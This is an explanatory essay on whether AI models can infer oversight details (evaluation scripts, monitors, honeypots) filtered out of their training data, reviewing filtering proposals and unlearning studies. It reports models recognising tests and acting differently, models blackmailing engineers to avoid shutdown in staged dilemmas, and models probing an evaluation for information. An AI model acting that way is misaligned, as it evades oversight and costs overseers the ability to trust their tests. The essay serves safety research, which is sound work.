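# Can capable AI models work out oversight details that were removed from their training data?

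## What would be removed from the training data, and what would be kept?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, the text a developer trains it on before shaping it into an assistant. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a corpus that can contain trillions of fragments. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts, and a good deal of what people have written about AI systems, including how people test them.

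Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the basis of most training sets, according to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, and technical choices about how to process it have a large effect on what those sets contain. Researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington compared three common tools for extracting text from web pages. Only 39 percent of the pages appeared in the output of more than one tool. So every training set already leaves out part of the web, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

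In data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents or passages before training so that the model never learns from them. In a project on biological risk described by the University of Oxford, researchers used keyword lists and a classifier (a program that learns to recognise high-risk text) to cut about 8–9 percent of the dataset, then trained new models from scratch on the rest. Unlearning has the same aim, but the developer acts after training, changing the model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge.

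According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering works against some undesired capabilities, but it is expensive at the scale of pretraining, filters make mistakes, and the quality of the dataset can suffer. Filtering also doesn't affect what a model encounters after pretraining. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

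### Evaluations, monitors and honeypots

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer or an outside body. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some tests measure ability in fields such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things the model wasn't asked to do. The developer can then fix any problems, test again, and decide whether to release the model.

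A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that checks a model's outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of misconduct. Monitors can work during ordinary use as well as during tests.

A honeypot is a staged situation that gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave. Developers use it to see whether the model takes that chance, so they can catch faults in time to address them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a well-known case in which its researchers placed models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of the models sometimes took egregious actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safety training.

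A staged test is poor evidence of a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness, or verbalized evaluation awareness when the model states the recognition in its reasoning or answer. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, allows that models may understand their testing and monitoring better than researchers currently believe. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That worry is the main reason for wanting to remove oversight material from the training data.

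### Three levels of knowledge

"Oversight material" covers very different kinds of information, as an example from retail shows. Suppose a chain of hardware shops wants to know how its clerks treat customers when no manager is around. The purpose of a staged test is to find this out, which an open inspection can't do because people are on their best behaviour in front of an inspector. The test's general form is that someone poses as a customer. The particular instance is that on the second Thursday in March a man walks into the Leeds branch with a kettle and no receipt, and the clerk passes if she explains the returns policy within five minutes.

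Purpose, form and instance differ in how widely they are known and how long that knowledge stays useful. Anyone can understand the purpose, and it hardly changes over decades. People in the trade generally know the form. Very few people know about the kettle, and that knowledge is much less useful after that Thursday unless the chain uses the same script again.

The same levels apply to AI models. A honeypot's purpose is to find out how a model acts when misconduct seems possible and unobserved. Its form is an invented situation that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. The instance is the actual script, the stage of development at which the developer runs it, and the score that counts as a failure. An alignment concept is a general idea about AI safety, such as why a model might behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. An operational detail is a specific fact about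 how somebody carries out oversight, such as which test, scenario, threshold or monitor they use.

### Where the line falls

Partial exclusion by specificity means removing the operational details of oversight from the corpus while keeping the alignment concepts. The training data could still include any material on why developers monitor AI models, but not descriptions of the specific checks they use.

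The filter would keep text about the purpose of oversight and remove details of specific instances. General descriptions of how oversight works are harder to classify, but in practice most of them would stay too. NPR, for example, has already explained how evaluators work in terms any listener can follow. Removing even the basic idea of a staged test would mean removing a lot of journalism and textbook material, and the filtering would then hardly be partial.

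The clearest statement of the proposal is *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026), a post by Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research, a research group in Cambridge, England. Tice suggests that when a model could be dangerous, its developer should keep descriptions of specific tests, oversight methods and training environments out of the training data. Tice hopes this would make "metagaming" (roughly, a model's reasoning about how people train or score it, rather than about the task) less useful and preserve the ability to catch alignment failures in the short term. Tice says that the reasons rely heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that Geodesic is still running experiments.

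The word "specific" is ambiguous here, though. A named, published test that several developers have used for years is specific in the sense that one can point to it. But most writing about it describes the kind of thing it measures and why, which is general form.

Papers are harder still. A paper might spend eight pages arguing that staged tests catch faults that plain questions miss, then give the full scenarios and pass marks in an appendix. Removing the whole paper would lose the argument, but keeping it would leave the details in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper, presents a way to filter individual tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) instead of whole documents, using classifiers that use a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. The paper's remedy for imperfect classifier labels is to lower the threshold for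 removal, which catches more of the target but also cuts more harmless text. In the hypothetical paper, the harmless text next to the details is the argument that partial exclusion is meant to keep. Sometimes the details can't be separated from the argument because they are its evidence, and a reader who cannot see the scenarios has little reason to believe the conclusion.

Reports by outside evaluators raise the same difficulty. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will publish two reports on its work inside the company. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, so some details may never reach the web. The rest will be public and could be included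 in the next model's training data.

A rule about specificity does not settle what to do with accounts of AI incidents, which are dual-use knowledge, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's models became fixated on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. Engineers need detailed post-mortems to avoid a repeat. But Kyle O'Brien (2026), who also works at Geodesic, points out that without filtering, future models will train on discussion of the incident, including those post-mortems. He says it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developer's.

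### From whole websites to narrow topics

The proposal began in a much blunter form, in Beren Millidge's *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* (2023). In his view, a deceptive model would need to know that it is in training, how training works, what its overseers encourage and look for, and how they can examine it. He argues that a model missing a large part of this knowledge would be very unlikely to deceive even moderately competent overseers at the first attempt. Much of this information is on the web, so he proposes removing it from the training data. His simplest version drops LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI alignment, along with the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. He guesses that this would eliminate about 80 percent of the material he wants removed, but gives no calculation.

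Millidge also noted that a model that has read no alignment research will be a poor assistant to alignment researchers, and that some safety plans depend on such assistants. He proposes pretraining the model without the material, screening it for safety by whatever other means exist, and only then fine-tuning it on the research, under close watch. He would still withhold a second category of information, essentially operational detail, even from this trusted assistant. This category includes the exact protocols for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).

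He worried less that the removal would hurt general ability. Posts from the two forums are a tiny part of a modern corpus, and developers already discard text for reasons he finds less principled, such as copyright. He was a little less sure about removing machine-learning papers, because their quality might make them more valuable than their volume suggests, but he was willing to accept the loss.

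A reader proposed the narrower version in the comments, objecting that filtering out entire sites was too crude to bring much benefit. The reader suggested having GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, search the dataset for a small set of topics, along the lines of how developers will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

However, narrowing the filter weakens Millidge's case in one respect that the exchange did not address. He was confident because he thought a model could almost certainly not derive the missing information from scratch. But in the same passage he granted that deriving nearly all of it was "not impossible" for a system that could draw on most of the internet, which a model could still do if the filter removed only a few narrow topics.

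By 2025, people who train models from scratch were considering the idea. O'Brien had just published the biological-risk study with colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI lab), the AI Security Institute and Oxford. A reader responded to his announcement by wondering about filtering out everything on AI alignment. O'Brien replied that he was already studying how much popular pretraining datasets discuss AI safety, including evaluation protocols and AI control. AI control is a field that looks for ways to use a model safely even if nobody can trust it. He hoped to then train models without this knowledge and see how their behaviour changed, but said the work was in its early stages. Since then, O'Brien and three co-authors, including Tice, have pretrained models with and without information relevant to subverting oversight. The filtered models had significantly less of that knowledge but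 retained general knowledge of machine learning.

A 2026 LessWrong post proposes much broader filtering for a different reason. Its author worries that safety research and stories about hostile AI teach a model what sort of character an AI has, and wants developers to reduce the amount of such text and add stories about helpful AIs. The post relies on the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), although O'Brien, who worked on that study, says the team did not make filtering a central recommendation. A filter aimed at character would remove a film plot about a murderous computer but could keep a table of test thresholds, whereas partial exclusion would remove the table and could keep the film plot.

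### What developers say they filter

Developers' public statements about filtering concern material other than oversight details. OpenAI said in the model card for its open-weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has tested filters for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, the developer lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data as filtering targets, and promises to tailor detection to individual harms in future. The discussion under O'Brien's posts also mentions Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, which has said that it used data filtering on a new model amid fears about hacking.

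None of these statements mentions evaluations, monitors or honeypots.

The silence is weak evidence about what developers do, because they publish so little. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data in this way, "and who knows if they do it". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026, though much smaller teams had produced one.

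Outsiders can learn little more by guessing from a model's answers. One commenter on Millidge's post noticed that ChatGPT could explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training assistants on people's ratings, but denied that OpenAI had trained it that way. The commenter inferred that OpenAI had already removed some of the model's knowledge about itself. The denial could equally have come from later training or a mistake.

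The main objection to partial exclusion is that a model can rederive the removed knowledge from what the filter left in. According to this objection, a model that understands why evaluations, monitors and honeypots exist can infer their likely form unaided, so removing the details achieves little.

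## What is the argument that removal is pointless, and who makes it?

Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. The alignment concepts that the filter keeps state what oversight is for.
2. The purpose of oversight narrows the forms it can take.
3. A capable model can work from the purpose to the likely forms.
4. What the model infers is precise enough to change its behaviour.
5. So removing the operational details makes no practical difference.

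This argument is a reconstruction, because the people who raised the objection online mostly did so in a sentence or two, and each left out some of the steps. Spelling out the steps helps because any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

### What would make each step false

Step 1 is close to true by definition, because partial exclusion keeps the text that explains why developers test and monitor models. A broader filter would make the step less certain. Millidge's original plan to drop whole alignment forums, for example, would have removed many of these explanations along with the details. Even then, a model would have read about school exams, tax audits and restaurant inspectors, and might apply the idea of oversight to itself, so a developer can't do much to make this step false.

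Whether the purpose narrows the form (step 2) depends on the detail. In the hardware-shop example, someone who knows that the chain wants to see its clerks' unguarded behaviour can guess that somebody will pose as a customer. But they can't work out Leeds, a kettle or a five-minute limit from the purpose, because the chain could have picked a toaster and ten minutes instead. Step 2 is false for any detail that a developer picked more or less arbitrarily from many equally good options.

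In a 2026 online discussion of filtering, a participant pointed out that existing dangerous technologies could in principle be rederived, since humans worked them out once already. Oversight differs from the weapons cases that people usually argue about, because chemistry and physics constrain weapons work in the same way for everyone, while a pass mark is something a team chooses. Two competent teams with the same purpose could set different pass marks, and a model can't work out which one a given team chose from the purpose alone.

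Step 3, about capability, would be false if models couldn't make the inference, or if they made it only when asked. For example, a model might list sensible ways to check an AI when a user asks for them, yet never use those ideas during a coding task. Another participant in the 2026 discussion doubted that reasoning could easily make up for missing knowledge. This person suggested, as a guess, that a model might find it disproportionately hard to invent something in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) when the entire pattern is missing from what it has learned.

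A LessWrong user who wanted writers to be able to opt their posts out of training data thought that most smart people would fail if they were in the position of a misaligned AI trying to take over the world. The user expected to do much better, largely from having read so much about how people evaluate and monitor models. If that is right, general intelligence is not enough to succeed, at least at the human level. However, the comparison doesn't separate knowing the details from knowing the concepts. Most smart people haven't read the general arguments either, so a filter that removed only the details might leave much of the advantage in place.

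Step 4 concerns how precise a model's knowledge must be. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, Millidge writes that a misaligned model would need "almost perfect knowledge" of its situation and its overseers to deceive them during tests. If he is right, guessing the general form of a test would help the model little, and the step fails. Anyone who argues that removal is pointless therefore has to hold that less precise knowledge would be enough.

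The shop shows what "rougher" could mean. A clerk who has worked out only that some customers are testers may start being polite to everyone, without knowing anything about the kettle. Her behaviour has changed, but the chain would welcome this, and its test would still accurately show how she treats customers. The chain should worry if she is polite only to testers, which would require her to tell them apart. So "precise enough to change its behaviour" has to mean precise enough to make a model behave differently under test than elsewhere. The step is false if inference gives a model only a general suspicion.

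Even if all of this holds, the conclusion in step 5 doesn't quite follow. The earlier steps show that a model can infer something useful about oversight, but "no practical difference" also requires the inferred version to be about as good as the removed text. A model that learned a published scenario in training may recognise it, while one that has only worked out that such scenarios probably exist has to guess and may be wrong. The conclusion is false if that difference affects what models do.

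### Arguments about superintelligence

The bluntest statements of the objection concern AI systems far more capable than today's. In the comments under a post about how private alignment research should be, one commenter called the choice of which alignment writing ends up in training data "a very small lever". Another participant asked whether it would be hard to get developers to exclude the texts, or whether exclusion would achieve little even if it were easy. The commenter answered that it would achieve little even then, because a system capable of taking over the world could generate those ideas for itself, and if it strongly wanted to take over, small amounts of training text wouldn't change its motives.

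The point about motives doesn't apply to partial exclusion, which aims to change a model's knowledge rather than its motives. The point about ideas is the relevant objection, but the commenter assumed a system able to take over the world. Such a system could presumably work out a good deal about how people would try to stop it. That gives little reason to think a less capable model could do the same, and another participant suggested that training text might matter more at intermediate stages.

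The phrase "those ideas" is also vague. The person who asked the question later listed the texts they had in mind. Some were fairly specific, such as descriptions of tricks for evading safety measures. Others would help a model predict what safety researchers might do. The exchange therefore bears somewhat on operational details, but in their answer the commenter didn't distinguish between thinking up a safety measure that somebody might use and knowing which one a particular company uses.

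*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to a different proposal. Some people have argued that everyone should avoid discussing how a sufficiently smart AI would turn against humans, in case future models pick up the idea from the web. The page replies that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can figure out for itself that "resources are useful" and that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The coffee line is a stock example in AI safety of how a robot with any errand has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

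These ideas are very easy to rederive because they hold for almost any goal in almost any setting, whereas a fact such as which honeypot a developer ran last spring is specific to one developer and one time. One could accept everything on the page and still think it worthwhile to remove operational details from a corpus. According to the page, silence would also cripple humanity's ability to understand the situation and respond. That is a good reason not to ask people to stop writing, but under partial exclusion everyone can go on publishing while the developer leaves some of what they publish out of the training data.

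A footnote on the page is in slight tension with the rest. It recounts how version 3 of xAI's model Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and how version 4 read the posts about this and adopted the same identity. The footnote blames xAI's engineering rather than the people who posted. That is fair, but by this account text on the web did affect how a present-day model behaved. The claim that such text has no effect on the danger is about superintelligence, so the Grok case doesn't contradict it, but the case does show why the claim can't simply be applied to current models.

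### Arguments that reach nearer models

In another forum thread, a commenter said that keeping a superintelligence ignorant of certain concepts "sounds impossible". The commenter thought that even the "real AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most mental work) they expected soon would be able to reason and learn, so it would quickly rediscover any concepts left out of its training data. A developer could prevent this by building a system that can't reason and learn during use, but that would make it less capable, and the commenter thought developers were unlikely to accept that.

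This comment gives a reason to think capable models can work out what was removed, which other objectors take for granted. Developers badly want their models to have the ability that makes rederivation possible. But the thread was about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and the commenter spoke of concepts. Partial exclusion doesn't remove any concepts, so the model would have none to rediscover. The objection needs the model to rediscover specifics, which the comment doesn't claim it can do. The commenter also didn't think removal had to work all the way up to dangerous AGI, because developers can use other alignment techniques alongside it.

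In a discussion of filtering out weapons knowledge, a commenter made a similar claim about specifics. They suggested that a filtered model might refuse or fail a direct question about building a weapon, yet infer the instructions from general knowledge if someone described the desired result in other words. As in the objection to partial exclusion, the model would work from general knowledge to the removed details. But here it would use physical laws to fill the gap, and the commenter gave no example of a model doing this.

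In a debate about whether researchers should publish their safety plans, a commenter made an argument that doesn't depend on whether AI models can infer missing details. The commenter reasoned that publishing the plans would be a threat only if an AI were misaligned and could do significant damage with them, but couldn't do similar damage without them. The commenter thought very few systems would ever fit this description.

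If so, removal is pointless even when a model can't rederive anything, because a dangerous model doesn't need the information. The argument also concerns plans, which are much closer to operational details than "resources are useful" is. However, it depends on an assumption about how AI will develop. The original post's author replied that slow progress would leave a longer period in which models were dangerous only with the plans. The author also pointed out that ChatGPT can analyse how specific safety plans could be exploited, but this doesn't show how well a model would do without a plan to analyse.

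Another of the commenter's reasons for publishing was that secrecy would make it harder for alignment researchers to coordinate and recruit. Like the worry about silence, this is an objection to withholding plans from people, not to leaving the plans out of a training set.

Millidge also considers this objection, as the last of four counterarguments in *The case for removing alignment and ML research*. The filter won't catch everything, and a superintelligent AI might infer enough of what was removed for the removal not to matter. He grants that this may be true but says nobody knows yet, and he thinks it highly unlikely that removal would have little or no impact. He would go ahead anyway because he considers the downside fairly small and the potential benefit large.

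Of these statements of the objection, this one comes closest to operational details, because the material Millidge wants to remove includes countermeasures for detecting misaligned models. But he was defending a very broad filter, so his confidence may not extend to the narrower version.

### Does a plausible argument count as evidence?

The claim most relevant to present models appeared in early 2026, in the same discussion of filtering. The discussion began when Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering as a way to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. One reason was that filtering out only very specific information had relatively small effects. A reader wondered what had changed, since Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*,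 had reported encouraging results from Anthropic the previous August.

A commenter suggested that filtering might matter less as models generalise better, "since the model can effectively infer the missing parts from what it does know".

Another participant found this plausible but saw no evidence for it. The participant thought it much more likely that Anthropic had switched to cheaper methods than that it had scaled up the earlier work and found conclusive results contradicting it. The participant also noted that much of Wei's explanation consisted of predictions. For example, Wei expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools. Wei also acknowledged that more effort could have brought more progress.

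Someone replied that there was "plenty of evidence" and that LessWrong users generally mean evidence in the Bayesian sense, so good arguments for a claim basically always count as evidence for it.

That is correct, but a convincing argument may be only weak evidence. In the Bayesian sense, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the factor by which the odds should change. As an invented example, suppose people can find a convincing argument for nine in ten true claims of this kind and six in ten false ones. Hearing a convincing argument then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which should raise someone's confidence from 50 percent to 60. If an experiment would come out positive nine times in ten when the claim is true and one time in ten when it is false, a positive result multiplies the odds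 by 9 and should raise the same person's confidence from 50 percent to 90. The sceptic was asking for evidence like the experiment, but the reply only repeated the argument.

Some evidence points the other way. Rathi (2026) found that token-level filtering of medical text became more effective as training compute grew, which one wouldn't expect if larger models simply filled in what was missing. This doesn't refute the commenter, because the models used far less compute than leading ones and the comparison is based on how well they predicted text, not whether they could reason their way to a missing fact.

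One commenter asked whether testing any of this with new pretraining runs would be too expensive. Another estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, which a large company would hardly notice. A researcher who had worked on an earlier filtering study asked whether Anthropic had run the relevant experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher wanted a proper study of how the effects of filtering change with scale, but said a shortage of compute had held it up. Such a study would need many runs at many sizes, which would cost much more than one small run.

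One argument in the discussion for giving up on filtering doesn't depend on inference from training data. Even if a filter left no dangerous knowledge in the model, the model could still find the information through web search and tools, or by reasoning about material in its prompt. Preventing that would take other safeguards, which, the argument goes, would make the filter unnecessary. This is a reasonable worry about oversight details too, wherever a model has web access. But looking something up is different from rederiving it, and the argument doesn't show that a model without access could work out the missing details.

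Almost everyone in the discussion was talking about weapons. Wei added that the tradeoff could look quite different for misalignment, and that he wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control. Another commenter noted that Anthropic had been trying to keep its models below a very low threshold of weapons-related ability, even when they had tools. This commenter argued that sabotage and evading monitoring depend more on what a model can do without tools, so the disappointing results need not apply there.

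### The strong and the weak conclusion

Some people who raise the objection conclude that removal is useless, because any model worth worrying about can infer what it needs. The "very small lever" comment comes close to this view. Others conclude only that removal becomes less useful as models become more capable, so it may help with one generation of models and do little for a later one.

Several people who favour filtering already accept the weak conclusion. O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve. He was discussing dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, where attackers can also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning or supply it in the prompt, so models' ability to infer it is only part of his reason. In the thread about rediscovering concepts, the person defending removal came to agree it was only a stopgap against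 misuse. An advocate of excluding cybersecurity and biorisk knowledge from training claimed it would help with near- and medium-term models, but expressly did not claim it would significantly reduce the risks from superintelligence.

A developer could test the two conclusions by training two models in the same way, except that one never sees the operational details of oversight. If the strong conclusion is right, the two models should behave alike under tests and monitoring. If only the weak one is right, they should behave differently, but the difference should shrink as models become more capable. That difference could remain large enough to justify the filter for years, or it could already be close to zero.

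An argument about superintelligence can't show that removing oversight details from training data is pointless for today's models. That would take evidence that these models already infer the missing details, and that their guesses are about as useful to them as the details themselves would be.

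## When does a removed fact remain derivable from what is kept?

Steps 1 and 2 of the objection are about the training data, not any particular model. They concern whether the alignment concepts the filter keeps are enough to reconstruct the operational details it removes. Unlearning researchers have studied a general version of this problem, because a fact a developer deletes from a model often follows from other facts the developer wanted to keep.

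### Removing the tiger and keeping the zebra

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which are concepts built from axioms. In their example, the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. They define a cat as anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops.

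Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model to stop it from reasoning about tigers. The model still has every feature that makes up a tiger, because it needs those features for other animals. Removing "striped" as well would damage what it knows about zebras. So a user can describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers much as it did before the removal. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", which means using the prompt to put back knowledge that the model lost or never had.

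The argument applies to data filtering as much as to unlearning. At best, unlearning could produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on any text about tigers, and a user can still explain tigers to that model. *UnUnlearning* argues this from examples and doesn't test it experimentally, but the point is hard to dispute for a concept that can be explained in one sentence.

However, the example doesn't show that a model would arrive at tigers unaided, because the user supplies the definition. Six features allow 63 combinations, and with the tiger gone, the model has names for two of them, the cat and the zebra. Nothing in the features indicates which of the other 61 is a real animal. The user's definition restores that removed information.

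Oversight is slightly easier for a model to work out, because its purpose gives the model a reason to combine the parts. A model that has read about tests, concealment and misconduct, and about why developers want to observe unguarded behaviour, has most of what it needs to work out the general idea of a honeypot. A particular honeypot has many more parts, such as its script and pass mark, and the purpose gives the model no reason to choose most of them.

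### When the kept facts settle the answer

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define what it takes for a removed fact to stay removed. They start with the set of facts a model knows, K, and a set of rules for deducing one fact from others, R. An unlearning method removes some of the facts, U. The deductive closure, written Ω(K \ U, R), contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them when someone applies the rules as often as possible. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if k is not in that closure:

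k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

If the model has lost the target but the target still follows from the rest, the unlearning is only superficial.

Their main example is an invented family. The target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the target fact follows directly.

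To block this deduction, the developer has to remove either the marriage or the paternity along with the target. But the model can still deduce the marriage if it knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, and the paternity if it knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt. The developer has to keep working backwards, removing facts until the target can't be derived from those that remain.

Wu and colleagues call a set of removed facts a minimal deep unlearning set if it blocks every route to the target and putting any of its facts back would make the target deducible again. There is usually more than one such set. For instance, the developer could remove the model's knowledge of the marriage and keep its knowledge of the paternity. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

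### How much has to go?

For their experiment, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules for the family relationships. They had considered using real facts but found few usable cases in which one fact followed from others. They attributed this partly to gaps and errors in existing databases and the difficulty of checking what a model knows.

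They fine-tuned four models on the invented facts: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. Then they tried to make each model deeply unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target fact.
- Negative preference optimization also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model can drift from its original state.
- The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original.
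- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar overtrained copy to adjust which words the model is likely to produce.

Two scores measured success. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for the set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. No method averaged 0.8 or more on both scores with any model. Among the runs with a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which lost nearly a quarter of the other facts to remove one. The Who's Harry Potter method kept between 7 and 21 percent of the other facts.

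The losses were greatest among the facts most closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships.

Deep removal doesn't logically require as much damage as these numbers show. Deeply unlearning one fact could mean removing more than ten, but ten facts are only about 1.4 percent of the 700 in the dataset, so most of the damage came from the imprecision of the unlearning methods. Filtering the data before training would avoid that kind of damage, but the filter would still have to find all ten facts in a corpus that doesn't come with a list of rules.

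The scores also don't measure whether a model makes the deduction. Wu and colleagues were worried about a person extracting the two remaining facts from the model and combining them. The objection to partial exclusion holds only if the model combines them itself.

### Two follow-ups with newer models

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by asking the models themselves indirect questions. In one example, the removed fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and they asked on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. They wrote questions for six kinds of reasoning, including elimination (ruling out every alternative but one) and rejecting a claim because one of its consequences is false.

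The score is the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning, so 100 means the model answers none of the questions correctly and 0 means unlearning had no effect. The score depended heavily on the kind of question. With the task vector method on the Llama model, it was 59.0 for direct questions and 63.5 for simple chains of facts, but only 27.6 for questions that required working backwards. A newer method called PALU, tested on Qwen3-14B, scored 80.4 on direct questions but −0.9 on those that required working backwards, which means it did not reduce accuracy on them at all.

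A month later, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a way to remove the supporting facts without ruining the model. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base on facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both. For each model, they picked the 100 target facts with the most supporting chains of this kind. They then compared removing the targets alone, removing them with every supporting fact they had found, and removing them with a "minimum cut", a minimal set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every chain found.

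They ran the comparison with five unlearning methods. The results below are for a version of negative preference optimization that also retrains the model on facts it should keep. "Chains weakened" measures the loss of confidence in the supporting chains, from 0 (no effect) to 1. "Nearby answers unchanged" is the share of answers that stayed the same for neighbouring, unrelated facts.

| What Wang and colleagues removed | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
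|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut gets most of the benefit with a modest loss of other abilities. The tradeoff is much worse on Gemma. Two of the other methods reached a perfect 1.000 for forgetting on Gemma when they removed all the supporting facts, but the model's scores for nearby facts and for reasoning both fell to zero. A model that can't answer anything also can't recall the target, so a perfect forgetting score doesn't mean the model is still usable.

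Removal also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, with the minimum cut, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because their search found fewer of the chains behind the additional targets. The drop matters for oversight because a developer removing operational details would have far more than 200 targets.

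Neither study is clear evidence of rederivation, because an unlearned model that answers an indirect question correctly may have reasoned its way back to the fact or may never have lost it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods suppress what a model outputs while its internal representations still hold the knowledge. *REDaCT* (2026), which deals with models that write out their reasoning, defines the goal of unlearning as keeping that reasoning from revealing the forgotten information or indirectly reconstructing it. If a developer instead filters the fact out of the data before training, the model has no hidden copy of it, so the failures of unlearning are weak evidence that filtering would fail too.

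### When the kept facts only make the answer likely

The rule about Camila's child works in the invented family, but in a real one Wyatt could be her stepson. Most everyday inferences also make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, so a definition based on strict deduction misses them.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed rules for this reason in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Suppose a developer removes the fact that someone is the chief executive of a company. The model may still retain the facts that this person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, since other people also attend board meetings, but together they make it a good guess.

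Wei and colleagues had a second AI model rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the target, instead of checking for a proof. They chose 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested five unlearning methods in several versions. The measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20 percent in most cases when related facts were taken into account, and by more than 30 percent in more than half of cases.

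One of their cases shows how weakly the remaining facts can support the removed one. After unlearning, a model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The second model correctly inferred the missing fact from these two. They didn't guarantee it, because a property company can hire more than one architect.

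The purpose of oversight is even more loosely related to its details, since many of the details are arbitrary choices. Deep unlearning only tests whether a detail follows from what is kept, and here the answer is nearly always no. It doesn't measure how much the purpose reveals about the details.

### Measuring what the purpose leaves open

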